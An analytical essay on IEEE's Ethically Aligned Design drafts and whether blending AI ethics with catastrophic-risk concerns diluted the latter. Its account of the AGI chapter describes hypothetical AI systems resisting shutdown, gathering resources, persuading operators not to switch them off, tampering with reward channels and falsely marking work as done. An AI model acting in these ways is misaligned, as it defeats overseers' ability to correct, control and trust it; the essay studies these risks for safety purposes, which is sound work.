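# Did Ethically Aligned Design dilute attention to catastrophic AI risk by blending AI ethics with AI safety?

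## What was Ethically Aligned Design, and what is the dispute about?

*Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD) is a guide to the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, the term it prefers to the vaguer "AI". Volunteers working under the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published it in three versions between 2016 and 2019. The first two versions, both drafts, had a chapter on the safety of AI systems far more capable than any that existed then, alongside chapters on personal data, law and autonomous weapons. The 2019 edition left that chapter out. The dispute is about whether covering the most extreme dangers of AI alongside ordinary professional topics led engineers to take those dangers seriously or made them easier to overlook.

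### The guide and its standing

The IEEE is the world's largest technical professional organisation. The First Edition of its *Ethically Aligned Design* puts its membership in 2019 at over 420,000, in more than 160 countries. Its Standards Association develops technical standards by consensus and then had more than 1,900 in force, including the one behind Wi-Fi. Alan Winfield, who had worked in robot ethics for some years, became co-chair of the committee on general principles. In a blog post also titled *Ethically Aligned Design*, he gave the IEEE's role in the Wi-Fi standard as a reason for joining the work (Winfield, 2016).

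The IEEE Global Initiative, whose full name changed more than once, wrote the guide. Informal discussions began in late 2015, according to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Newman, 2017), a set of slides by a senior director of the Standards Association. The IEEE announced the launch in April 2016 as an Industry Connections programme, a format that the Standards Association uses to explore a subject before anyone drafts a standard on it. Anyone who cared about the ethics of AI and autonomous systems could join. The IEEE described the Initiative's purpose as getting beyond both "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" that surrounded the technology. It listed two products, the guide and proposals for standards projects, which became the P7000 series.

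The figures below come from the IEEE, except for the 2019 launch date, which comes from *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019) by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Some CSER researchers contributed to the guide.

| | 2016 draft | 2017 draft | 2019 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 13 December 2016 | December 2017 | 25 March 2019 |
| Experts involved | over 100 | more than 250 | more than 1,000 |
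| Main sections | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| Public feedback | over 200 pages | over 300 pages | |
| Form of advice | candidate recommendations | candidate recommendations | recommendations |

None of the three is an IEEE standard. According to its disclaimers, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) is also not a code of conduct, a position, a policy statement or a formal report. Members called their recommendations "candidate" so that nobody would take them as final, and the committees warned that their members might not yet agree on the content. The IEEE described the recommendations in the 2017 draft as the informed opinions of committee members, not its own views.

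The 2019 edition had somewhat more official standing than the drafts. It dropped the word "candidate", and the Standards Association's Board of Governors endorsed it. Because it now included policy recommendations, the IEEE treated it as a policy statement by one of its organisational units, which meant that a policy committee of the Board of Directors had to review it. Even so, a notice in the edition says that its views are not necessarily official IEEE policy, and the Standards Association's catalogue lists it as a white paper (IEEE, 2019). According to IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026), a position of the whole organisation needs the approval of the Board of Directors. IEEE issued such a position in April 2023. *Ethical Considerations of Autonomous Intelligent Systems (AIS)* (2023) supports the Initiative's process and publications and adopts the eight general principles of the 2019 edition,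 but it does not mention superintelligence. The chapter on highly capable AI appeared only in the drafts, so within the guide it never had more authority than the opinion of one committee.

### Ethics, safety and a doubtful subject

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs comparably to humans across intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would be an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. The drafts included a chapter titled "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", referred to below as "the AGI chapter". Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a civilisational scale, up to human extinction.

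AI ethics is work on the moral and social effects of AI, mostly of systems already in use. AI safety is work on preventing unintended and dangerous behaviour in AI systems, above all highly capable ones. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) says the two differ mostly in emphasis. In his account, AI ethics focuses on issues such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use, while AI safety focuses on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. Many writers call these concerns near-term and long-term. Häggström, a mathematician who places his work mainly on the safety side, would drop those labels because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years.

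The boundary between AI ethics and AI safety was also less visible in 2016 than it later became. Häggström recounts that Scott Aaronson, a leading quantum computing expert who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, admitted that only months earlier he had thought the two terms were near-synonyms. The fields' vocabulary overlapped too. In a report on workshops at the Hastings Center, the Carnegie Council described how leading AI researchers had proposed aligning the goals of advanced AI with those of humans to make future superintelligent machines safe, while a separate field had spent more than a decade trying to build ethical sensitivity into robots. A guide with "aligned" in its title could appeal to both groups, and combining their concerns in one volume may not have looked like a merger of rival camps to those involved.

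Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the idea of superintelligence back through Alan Turing in 1951 to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, but they add that academics wrote little about it for many years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the worry systematically but gave engineers nothing they could test. Existing systems were far from the capabilities he discussed, and they had a growing number of problems of their own. Two months before the first draft appeared, Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the opinion of Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, that superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". An engineer in those years could therefore dismiss the subject as too speculative to work on,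 or as a diversion from work that was already overdue. When the IEEE posted a notice of the 2016 draft on its policy site, the only reader to comment warned, in a tone close to the one the Initiative hoped to leave behind, that superintelligent systems would escape any ethics that humans imposed on them and endanger all biological life.

### Two readings of the same arrangement

On the legitimacy reading, the broad frame helped catastrophic risk gain acceptance as a proper subject for professional work, which advocates for that concern could not have achieved themselves. An engineer who would have put down a pamphlet on superintelligence could open a guide to accountability and data protection from a professional body and find a chapter on highly capable AI, set out like the others as a list of issues with recommendations. One of the committee's leading concerns, that safety may be hard to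 retrofit, would also be familiar to anyone who has had to repair a bad design after delivery. The guide could reach people outside engineering too. Winfield noted that the Initiative included diplomats and representatives of the United Nations, the US State Department and the World Economic Forum, and the IEEE expected parts of the guide to feed into formal standards. A separate document on superintelligence would mostly have reached readers who already agreed with it. Baum argued more generally for the broad approach, saying that present and future AI are not very distinct problems, and that a profession that stopped pursuing technology for its own sake would be better placed to deal with both.

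The dilution argument holds that Ethically Aligned Design obscured the urgency of the risk from superintelligence by giving it a chapter in the same format as the others. Society can notice and correct most of the harms in the guide. A bank, for example, can withdraw a biased lending model and compensate the people it turned down. But after the loss of control over a superintelligent system, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake, so the work has to be done beforehand. The neighbouring subjects also compete better for a working group's time, because privacy has statutes and paying customers, and people who suffer discrimination can complain, sue and vote. A company could act on the convenient chapters, ignore the one on superintelligence and still tell its shareholders that it drew on the IEEE's guidance. Newman lists the Initiative's stated wish to reduce fear among the reasons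 for its creation, and that wish fit poorly with a warning that some of the fear might be justified. Worst of all, on this view, the chapter gave everybody reason to assume that somebody competent was already handling the problem.

No author appears to have argued either reading at length about *Ethically Aligned Design* specifically. Both are reconstructions from wider arguments about how to present AI risk, stated here as strongly as possible. The closest thing to them is a thread on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is a common subject, titled *IEEE released the first draft of their AI ethics guide*. A commenter from CSER thought the important thing was that a good section on long-term safety "showed up in a major IEEE output" at all. The commenter had attended the workshop in The Hague that worked on the section, so was not a neutral judge. Another reader dismissed the guide as a string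 of buzzwords. A third was surprised that it was not much worse, but complained that its laughable parts made it harder for serious people to take it seriously. That is almost a dilution argument, except that the weak parts discredit the serious ones by association rather than crowd them out.

In the broader literature, the usual complaint is that AI safety takes attention away from AI ethics. Häggström expected each camp to accuse the other, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Few people have argued that ethics crowds out safety, but that is weak evidence about whether it does.

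### What "dilution" could mean

The dilution charge is that the guide reduced attention to catastrophic risk by presenting it among many other issues. This could mean at least five things, and proving one would not prove the others.

1. Catastrophic risk took up a smaller share of the text from one version to the next, which anyone can count.
2. It had a less prominent place. A topic can keep its pages and still vanish from the executive summary or from the general principles, which are the parts that busy people read.
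3. The wording became weaker, either between versions or by comparison with what the same contributors wrote under their own names.
4. Less of it reached the standards. The 2019 edition names an inspiring committee for eight of the fourteen P7000 projects, so some of this traffic is traceable.
5. People did less work on the risk than they would otherwise have done.

Share, place, wording and standards are matters of record, but they are imperfect signs of attention. A section's share of the text can fall even if nothing is cut from it. The guide grew from eight sections to thirteen between the drafts, so if all sections were equally long, each original section would have dropped from 12.5 per cent of the text to 7.7 per cent. A chapter in a general guide can also reach more people than a specialist report, even if most of the guide's readers skip it. If, to use invented numbers, 50,000 people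 opened the guide and one in twenty read the chapter on superintelligence, the chapter would have 2,500 readers, more than a specialist report with a circulation of 2,000.

The claim about work matters most, because pages and standards matter here only for their effect on work. It is also the hardest to check, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

### Compared with what?

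Instead of the blended guide, the IEEE could have published a separate document on the safety of highly capable AI, or nothing on the subject. On the dilution reading, the blended guide led to less useful work on catastrophic risk than a separate document would have. On the legitimacy reading, it led to more than would have happened if the IEEE had published nothing. Both readings are correct if the blended guide did some good and a separate document would have done more, so two people can defend different readings without disagreeing about the facts.

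They do disagree once they have to say which alternative was realistic. Let *p* be the probability that the IEEE, had it not blended the topics, would have issued a separate safety document. The expected result without the blend is then *pS* + (1 − *p*)*N*. If *S* is greater than *N*, the blend cost the cause something overall only when

*p* > (*B* − *N*) / (*S* − *N*).

With made-up values of 10 for *N*, 12 for *B* and 18 for *S*, the threshold is 2/8, or 25 per cent. Readers who think the IEEE of 2016 would never have endorsed a paper on superintelligence alone should count the blend as a gain, even if the chapter was thin, while those who think a separate paper was a realistic option and would have been much stronger should count it as a loss.

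The evidence on *p* is slight. An initiative that set out to calm fears, inside an organisation careful of its neutrality, seems unlikely to have published a stand-alone warning. But the IEEE mentioned in 2019 that the omitted chapter might still appear in another of its publications, so separate release was at least conceivable by then. It is also uncertain whether *S* exceeds *B*. Many engineers regarded the subject as a distraction, so a separate document might have gone unread or invited ridicule. If so, the dilution reading fails whatever the value of *p*.

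Comparing the years before and after 2016 cannot supply the missing quantities. Bostrom's book was already in circulation, AI was improving, and safety organisations were recruiting for their own reasons, so growth in safety work after the first draft is weak evidence of the draft's effect. Better evidence would be engineers who first met the subject in the guide, projects that cite the AGI chapter as their starting point, or organisations that declined to do safety work because they believed the guide had covered it. If all of these cases are very rare, the most likely explanation is that *B*, *S* and *N* were nearly equal and that the guide had little effect on catastrophic risk either way.

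## What did the drafts tell engineers about superintelligence?

In the 2016 draft, the AGI chapter came fourth of eight, between chapters on design methods and personal data. It opened with the hopeful claim that future AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and could bring unprecedented prosperity. The committee added that a good outcome was "by no means guaranteed" unless AI researchers worked for it. The chapter then set out four issues, two technical and two on general principles, with advice on each.

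### The people behind the chapter

IEEE listed six members of the committee, the fewest of any committee that wrote a chapter. The committee on embedding values in machines had 25. Malo Bourgon, one of the smaller committee's two co-chairs, was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful AI. He had a master's degree in engineering and had been at MIRI since 2012, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's profile *Malo Bourgon*. MIRI (2016) announced his promotion to second-in-command in March 2016, shortly before IEEE launched the Initiative.

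Richard Mallah, the other co-chair, was director of AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with both present and future AI. He also ran advanced analytics at Cambridge Semantics and chaired the Initiative's committee on autonomous weapons. The remaining members were Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley; Bart Selman, a professor of computer science at Cornell; Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Roman Yampolskiy, who directed a cyber security laboratory at the University of Louisville. At least five of the six worked for organisations concerned with advanced AI or had published on its dangers, so hostility to the subject among the co-authors cannot explain any mildness in the text.

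Others had some input. MIRI (2016) reported in its September newsletter that Bourgon had moderated a workshop on general AI and superintelligence at the Initiative's first meeting. But the chapter's sources come from a small specialist field. Its notes cite 19 books, papers and articles, excluding encyclopedia entries and a website. Committee members wrote or co-wrote six of them, and none came from an IEEE journal or conference. Several were only months old, so an engineer who followed the notes would have found the field's latest research as of late 2016.

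### Objectives that go wrong

The committee's main claim was that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable. It was referring to systems that optimise an objective function, a formula that scores each outcome. The problem arises when the formula leaves out something the designers care about.

Suppose a delivery company scores its software on the number of parcels marked as delivered by six o'clock. A weak program can raise the score only by finding shorter routes. A more capable one, with access to the company's records, might mark parcels as delivered when they haven't been. The scoring rule is equally wrong in both cases, but the weak program can't exploit the error.

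The committee took examples of such failures from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, including Christiano. A system might gain control of the channel that delivers its reward, as the parcel software does. It might learn well in one setting and then fail when conditions change, a problem researchers call distributional shift. Or it might do harm while trying out actions to see their effects, which a system that learns by trial and error has to do to some extent.

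None of that requires superintelligence. The committee went further when it discussed an argument by Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro about "convergent instrumental subgoals", which are intermediate aims that serve almost any final aim. More money, energy or computing power would help a system cure a disease or win at chess, and it could do neither if it were switched off. A sufficiently capable system could therefore come to acquire resources and protect itself without malice or a survival instinct. The committee reported the view that this was likely by default, unless the objective function explicitly discouraged it.

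That last condition makes the remedy sound easier than it is. A penalty for disabling the off switch doesn't cover a system that persuades the operator not to use it. Designers who try to list every forbidden strategy face the same difficulty they had with the objective, because a capable system may find one that nobody thought to list.

The committee advised engineers to prepare to spend much more effort on safety as capabilities grow. It asked teams to adopt a "safety mindset", analogous to the habit security expert Bruce Schneier described of looking for ways a system can fail. It also asked them to make their systems' reasoning intelligible to human operators, build secure environments for development and testing, and ensure that systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs or unfamiliar conditions. Engineers would recognise those aims, but a further one, corrigibility, was much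 less familiar.

### Corrigibility

A corrigible system lets its operators shut it down and modify it. The committee wrote that it should help them do so, or at least not resist. The term came from a 2015 workshop paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, including Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

A simple calculation, which is not in the chapter, shows why an off switch alone does not solve the problem. Suppose a system scores 10 points for finishing its task and none if the operators switch it off first, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they will. The system can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables it. The designers might instead award 12 points for being off, but then the system scores best by provoking the operators into pressing the switch. If being off earns exactly 10 points, the system gains nothing by disabling the switch or provoking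 its use, but it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working or including one in any new system it builds.

Soares and his colleagues left the problem of corrigibility open, but the committee put it at the end of its list of goals, in the same imperative form as the advice on transparency. An engineer could not have told from the wording that nobody yet knew how to guarantee corrigibility. The guide's standard layout of issue, background and candidate recommendation may be part of the reason, since it suits problems that already have a known good practice and made an unsolved research problem look like another item for a compliance checklist.

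### Why safety has to come early

The committee's second technical claim was that engineers may find it hard to add safety to a capable system after they have built it. Its example was the brain, which natural selection produced by hill-climbing, keeping each small change that worked. Brains are very hard to understand, and the committee wrote that rebuilding one so that people could trust it with great resources and unchecked power would be "quite an engineering feat". AI systems produced by brute-force search might be just as hard to align. Others might be fully understandable, but the committee expected real systems to fall somewhere in between, combining human design with trial and error.

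The committee had a better analogy for programmers, drawn from the C programming language. A program needs a way to find where a piece of text ends. One solution is to store the length first, so that "hello" becomes the number 5 followed by five letters. The designers of C instead put a zero byte after the last letter. This null-terminated format saves memory because one zero byte can end a text of any length, whereas a one-byte count can't exceed 255.

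Suppose a programmer sets aside 8 bytes for a user's name and somebody enters 20 letters. A simple copying routine copies until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of the name, so it writes 21 bytes, and the last 13 land in memory that belongs to something else. If that memory holds the address of the instruction the program should carry out next, an attacker who picks the right extra letters can take over the program. The committee described this flaw, called a buffer overflow, as still one of the most common and damaging kinds of software vulnerability. By the time the danger was clear, a vast amount of software depended on the old format.

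The committee suggested that C's designers could perhaps have avoided these problems if they had considered security along with memory and elegance. This slightly overstates how much the alternative would have helped, because a program that knows the length of a text still has to compare it with the space available, and careless programmers can omit that check too. The analogy still works as an argument for considering safety early, and accepting it required no belief in superintelligence.

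The analogy also leaves out the fear specific to the catastrophic case, that a mistake in a superintelligent system could remove the opportunity to fix anything afterward. People survived C's design flaw. They found overflows one at a time, issued patches and wrote safer languages, and the faulty programs did not resist repair. Readers would have learned only that late repairs are expensive, which they probably already knew.

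The committee advised engineers to make dangerous systems "safe by design", meaning that extra precautions should turn out to be unnecessary if everything goes according to plan. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators does not qualify merely because restrictions prevent it from doing so. Containment, monitoring and limits on action should serve as fail-safes, not as the first line of defence. Chemical engineers similarly distinguish a process that cannot explode from one that relies on a relief valve. They can often make a process safer by choosing a less reactive substance, but AI researchers had no agreed way to check a system's incentives, which made the committee's advice hard to follow.

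### Review boards, openness and the common good

The third issue was that researchers would face harder ethical and technical questions as their systems gained autonomy. They would have to judge whether a system might cause unforeseen harm, and perhaps whether the system, or a being it simulated, mattered morally. The committee added that cognitive biases could make researchers too optimistic about their own work.

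The committee recommended review boards, which were already common in medicine and social science. It said organisations that aimed to build very capable systems should appoint impartial experts from a range of fields and involve them from the start of a project. They should also decide in advance which events would trigger a special review, such as a system greatly exceeding expectations, rapidly improving itself or failing to be corrigible. To persuade employers, the committee pointed out that such boards also protect institutions from lawsuits and damage to their reputation. It named Google DeepMind and the company Lucid AI as organisations that already had one, citing an article on the news site Mashable by John C. Havens, the Initiative's own executive director.

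The triggers were specific by the standards of 2016, and a laboratory could at least learn from them what to watch for. But the committee gave the boards no power to halt a project. It described the boards as a resource for researchers and a means of evaluation, so a company could follow the advice fully and still continue a project over its board's objections.

The committee also asked for designs that would lead to good results "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". This is in tension with corrigibility. A system that always accepts modification by its operators is only as good as they are, so doing good whatever they want would sometimes require it to refuse them. The committee did not say how to reconcile the two aims.

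The fourth issue was again that AI could change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and the advice was mostly about openness. AI researchers had traditionally published freely, but commercial competition was putting that at risk. The committee wanted them to keep sharing safety research across companies and borders, and wanted institutions to let worried employees raise poor safety practices with the wider research community without fear of retaliation. It was more cautious about publishing other research. Citing Bostrom, it said researchers should weigh the benefits of openness against the risks of disclosure, because a successful system would matter a great deal to the economy and world politics.

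It ended with what Bostrom calls the common good principle, a moral norm that superintelligence should be developed "only for the benefit of all humanity" and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. In the chapter's introduction, the committee had quoted most of the same sentence but replaced Bostrom's opening word, "Superintelligence", with the less committal "future highly capable transformative AI systems". The norm has no procedure attached, and a company could endorse it without changing anything.

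### Changes in the second draft

MIRI (2017) reported in its July newsletter that Bourgon had moderated an IEEE workshop to revise a section of the guide. The chapter that followed in December kept the four issues but related the subject more closely to its readers' daily work.

One addition was advice on learning from human feedback. Instead of writing down a complete objective, designers can have people judge examples of a system's behaviour and train the system on a score that fits their judgements. MIRI's July newsletter listed a new paper on the method by OpenAI and DeepMind, with Christiano as lead author. The method directly addresses the first issue, misspecified objectives, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define. It does not fully solve the problem, since a system may learn to look good to its judges without behaving well.

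The committee also connected its concerns with faults in existing systems. This fixed a weakness of the first draft, where much of the advice applied only to teams whose systems were "intended to eventually become highly capable". An engineer who programmed lifts or hearing aids could skip that advice. If the same kinds of failure already occurred on a small scale, the chapter was relevant to many more people.

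People disagreed about whether small failures are a good guide to large ones. At the Hastings Center workshops, participants considered whether nearer-term work lays the foundations for controlling AGI or whether advanced systems pose challenges "of a totally different order", according to the Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation*. If the challenges are of a different order, then presenting superintelligence as an extension of today's bugs gives readers a reason to care about it but doesn't warn them that its problems would be different in kind.

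The second draft also called on people in the field to "de-stigmatize" safety work. This is the clearest sign in the drafts that the committee thought it still had to win acceptance for that work. As a statement of intent, it fits the legitimacy reading well, whatever its effect.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

The 2016 draft used the word "alignment" well before its AGI chapter, but with a different meaning. Because communities differ in their norms, the committee on embedding values advised identifying the norms of the community a machine will serve, building them into the machine, and then testing whether the norms of machines and people are compatible. In some cases the committee preferred the word "compatibility" to "alignment", because people may reasonably expect things of a robot that they would not expect of one another, such as destroying itself to save a human.

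The AGI committee used "align" to mean making a system serve its operators' interests, especially when the system is powerful enough to do great harm otherwise. The difficulty lies more in getting a machine to pursue what people intend, and to keep doing so as its abilities grow, than in local custom. A home-care robot could be well aligned in the first committee's sense if it respected the household's manners and privacy, but engineers would learn little from it about how to shut down a system that had an incentive to prevent shutdown.

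The tests also differ. The values committee's criteria included whether people approve of a system and trust it. Those measures make sense for a care robot but are poor ones for a system that can manipulate its operators, because it might score well on both. The committee did also call for adversarial tests, explanations of a system's inner workings and third-party evaluation, and it warned against excessive trust.

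That committee treated the two projects as one emerging field of research, and listed "machine ethics", "value alignment", "safe AI" and "friendly AI" among several names for it. Yet *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014), which the AGI committee recommended on the subject of review boards, had argued for a sharp distinction. Yampolskiy and Fox rejected attempts to attribute moral agency to all intelligent machines, as well as proposals to limit the harm from AI by constraining its behaviour. They wanted a new science of safety engineering based on what humans value. The values committee hoped to give machines explicit norms, which it described as instructions to act in defined ways in defined contexts. This looks much like the approach that Yampolskiy and Fox opposed.

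Bourgon sat on both committees, so the overlap in language may reflect a real hope of cooperation. But the draft had no passage explaining to newcomers that "alignment" changed meaning between chapters. Even "common good principle" had two senses, one of which was the values committee's method for settling conflicts between stakeholders. An engineer who had learned in the second chapter that alignment meant fitting in with a community's norms could easily have read the fourth as the same work continued with cleverer machines, a form of dilution that a page count would miss.

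### The conclusion that the chapter left out

The 2016 chapter does not contain the words "extinction" or "catastrophe". The nearest term is in the notes, which cite an essay by Yudkowsky from the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The strongest warnings in the main text are that unintended behaviour becomes "increasingly dangerous" and that small defects "could have a very large impact". The three additions to the second draft do not describe a worst case either.

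Most of the reasoning that leads to the worst case is nevertheless there.

| Step in the argument | The 2016 chapter |
|---|---|
| AI may come to exceed human abilities by far | Present, by reference to Bostrom |
| Its objective may differ from what its designers intended | Present, with examples |
| It would then tend to gather resources and protect itself | Present, as likely by default |
| People might be unable to stop or correct it | Implied by the advice on corrigibility |
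| The outcome could be extinction or a permanent loss of control | Absent |
| There might be no second attempt | Absent |

A careful reader could supply the missing steps, especially with Bostrom's book to hand, which has a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?". Someone reading quickly would have come away with a different impression, because apart from its title and the passages that quote or cite Bostrom's book by name, the chapter refers to superintelligent systems only once, in a sentence about how much prosperity they might bring. The committee called that prosperity unprecedented but did not say how bad the possible harm could be, and it gave no probability or date.

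The Initiative allowed blunt language. The weapons chapter, from a committee that Mallah also chaired, lists rapid escalation of conflicts, untraceable covert attacks, and "geopolitically dangerous" precedents among its issues. But wars and weapons were familiar, and nobody would seem eccentric for fearing them. The AGI chapter's writers did have to worry about seeming eccentric, as their later remark about stigma suggests. Years afterwards, Bourgon wrote openly of "the extinction threat from AI" in a post on MIRI's blog. AI had advanced a great deal by then, so the contrast does not prove that he held anything back in 2016, but the works cited in the AGI chapter had already made the threat explicit.

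The AGI chapter did not mention that some of its own sources thought human survival was at risk. A laboratory trying to build AGI needed to know what to do, and the chapter covered that in as much technical detail as the field could offer. The omission mattered more for an engineering manager who had money for one new programme and had to judge how much was at stake. In the draft's next chapter, on personal data, that manager could read about a European privacy regulation that companies would have to obey.

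## How much room did catastrophic risk get, and why was the chapter missing in 2019?

In the 2016 draft, the AGI chapter filled 7 of the 80 pages the committees wrote, or 8.8 per cent. A year later it had grown to 10 pages, but the total had grown to 244, so its share fell to 4.1 per cent. The 2019 edition has 273 pages of chapters but no AGI chapter.

### Counting pages

| | 2016 draft | 2017 draft | 2019 edition |
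|---|---|---|---|
| Pages of chapters | 80 | 244 | 273 |
| Number of chapters | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| Average chapter, in pages | 10 | 18.8 | 24.8 |
| AGI chapter, in pages | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| AGI chapter's share | 8.8% | 4.1% | 0% |

These counts run from the first page of the first chapter to the last page of the last chapter, so they leave out summaries, notes and biographies. The 2016 draft has 29 pages of information about the Initiative's Executive Committee, four times the length of its AGI chapter. If all 136 pages of that draft are counted, the AGI chapter's share drops to 5.1 per cent.

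The AGI committee's chapter was short from the start, and only the chapter on law, at six pages, was shorter. The longest chapter, on embedding values, had 14 pages, but its committee was four times as large, so the six people on the AGI committee wrote about twice as much per person. The chapter's share is also small when measured by issues, which page layout does not affect. The executive summary lists 59 issues across the eight chapters, and four of them, or 6.8 per cent, are the AGI committee's.

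Roughly seven tenths of the drop in the AGI chapter's share of the guide in 2017 came from IEEE adding new subjects. In 2016 the chapter was 70 per cent as long as the average chapter. If it had kept that ratio, the increase from eight chapters to thirteen would have cut its share to 5.4 per cent. Its share fell further, to 4.1 per cent, because it grew by 43 per cent while the average chapter nearly doubled in length.

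Even with a smaller share of the guide, the AGI chapter could have been read as much in total as before if the guide's audience grew. Assuming every reader reads the same number of pages, picked at random, the audience would have had to grow 2.1 times to make up for the smaller share. The number of experts involved grew about two and a half times between the drafts. If the audience grew as much, which is only a guess, people read no less of the chapter in total than before.

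The figures for the two drafts support the charge of dilution only in the sense that the chapter's share of the document shrank. They don't show that its placement or wording got worse. The 2019 edition left the chapter out entirely, which is harder to call dilution because a diluted subject is still present. But the document's broad scope made the omission easy. A guide with eleven chapters looks complete without a twelfth, so a newcomer in 2019 had little reason to suspect a gap. If IEEE had covered highly capable AI in a separate document, dropping the subject would have left it with no document to publish.

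Some readers would also count the weapons chapter as partly about catastrophic risk, because it warns about rapid escalation. That generous count raises the 2016 total to as many as 19 of 80 pages, or 24 per cent. The 2019 result stays the same, because IEEE left out the weapons chapter too.

### The last heading in the overview

Many readers of a long guide read only the summary at the front. IEEE's 2016 summary covered the chapters in order, with AGI fourth, and listed the committee's four issues in full. It opened with the prospect of unprecedented prosperity and cast no doubt on whether AGI was a real subject.

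For the 2017 draft, IEEE wrote a new overview that grouped the chapters under headings such as "Objectives" and "Foundations". The last heading, "Future Technology Concerns", covered AGI, autonomous weapons, mixed reality and affective computing, which deals with systems that detect or simulate emotion. The heading described these subjects poorly, because some of the technology already existed. The paragraph on affective computing mentions synthetic emotions "already deployed in some systems", and the one on mixed reality refers to headsets.

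IEEE titled the overview's AGI entry "Safety and Beneficence of Alleged Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". "Alleged" normally describes something that somebody claims exists or has happened, and hardly anybody in 2017 claimed to have built AGI. "Hypothetical" would have been accurate, whereas "alleged" suggests that the people raising the subject may be wrong to do so. The entry also attributes the warning about unintended behaviour in very capable systems to "some theories". Neither hedge appears in the parallel passage of the chapter itself, so anyone who read only the overview got a more sceptical account than the committee had written.

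The doubt may not have been aimed at AI safety in particular, because whoever drafted the overview seems to have distrusted large claims about machines in general. In the same overview, IEEE also wrote of the "alleged potential for autonomous capacity" of machines, and it repeated that phrase in 2019. IEEE thanked Peter Brooks, later a co-chair of the policy committee, for contributing to the overview, but didn't identify who wrote which part. The AGI committee probably didn't choose the word "alleged", since the list of committees a few pages later gives the committee's name without it. The phrase "some theories" was fair, because in 2017 people could only theorize about systems beyond human ability.

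Apart from its two hedges, the overview was blunter about risk than the 2016 summary. IEEE dropped the promise of prosperity and wrote of "considerable risk". It warned that unintended behaviour would become "difficult to correct" as well as dangerous, and that people probably could not align every AGI design with human interests.

That reader would not have learned from the overview what to do about it, though. The overview lists seven ethical considerations for autonomous weapons, most of them specific enough to act on, such as audit trails and the training of identifiable operators. Its only advice on AGI is to take care to find out how different architectures will perform as they become more capable. Review boards, corrigibility and the safety mindset appear only in the chapter. The subject was also absent from the five general principles on which the overview was meant to rest, which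 covered human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and misuse.

Placement is therefore stronger evidence of dilution than wording. The subject moved from the middle of the summary to the end, and three of its four listed issues disappeared or were no longer clearly stated. The wording became both more sceptical and more alarming.

### A comparison with Asilomar

The Asilomar AI Principles help test whether a broad scope must leave less room for catastrophic risk, because they too combine present and future concerns. The Future of Life Institute, where the AGI committee's co-chair Mallah worked, published them in January 2017 after a conference at Asilomar in California. Of the 23 principles, 5 concern research, 13 ethics and values, and 5 "longer-term issues". The last group makes up 21.7 per cent, about three times the AGI committee's share of issues in the 2016 draft. IEEE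 knew of the principles before it finished the second draft, since it thanked the Institute for them in the overview.

The longer-term principles also come last, so placement at the end does not by itself marginalize a subject. The language differs, however. One of the five calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". Neither adjective appears in the 2017 overview's entry on AGI. Another cites the lack of agreement about how capable AI might become as a reason to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Its drafters treated uncertainty as a reason for care, whereas IEEE's drafters responded to the same uncertainty with the word "alleged".

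A list of principles can more easily give the future a larger share because each entry takes only a sentence or two. The AGI committee had ten pages by then, with sources and technical advice, and an engineer could learn far more from them than from five sentences. The Institute also existed partly to reduce such risks and had organised the conference, so its success is a poor guide to what IEEE's reviewers would have accepted. Still, the example counts against the simplest version of the dilution argument, because putting present and future risks in one document did not require vague wording about extinction. The wording depended on who convened the group and who edited the result.

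### What remained in 2019

The first 20 pages of the 2019 edition contain the executive summary, the conceptual framework and the list of general principles. AGI and superintelligence appear there only in the acknowledgements. The edition also drops the heading "Future Technology Concerns". Of the subjects under that heading, only affective computing kept its chapter, which moved to "Implementation".

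Traces of the wider concern survive in general terms. IEEE ended its list of worries about autonomous systems with "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being". This could cover anything from loneliness to human extinction, but the items before it, such as privacy and loss of skills, suggest something milder. Under the seventh general principle, creators must guard against "all potential misuses and risks" of systems in operation. Taken literally, this includes losing control of a superintelligence, but few engineers would read it that way without prompting. The phrase "in operation" also focuses on risks after release, whereas the AGI committee had wanted engineers to act much earlier.

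In the 2019 edition, the closest thing to the missing AGI chapter is a recommendation, under the principle of human rights, that autonomous systems should "always be subordinate to human judgment and control". That aim is as strong as any in the drafts. But the AGI chapter had explained why a capable system might resist control, and without that explanation the recommendation looks like an instruction to install an off switch. The 2016 version of the principle had also required systems to be "verifiably safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", a clause missing from the 2019 version.

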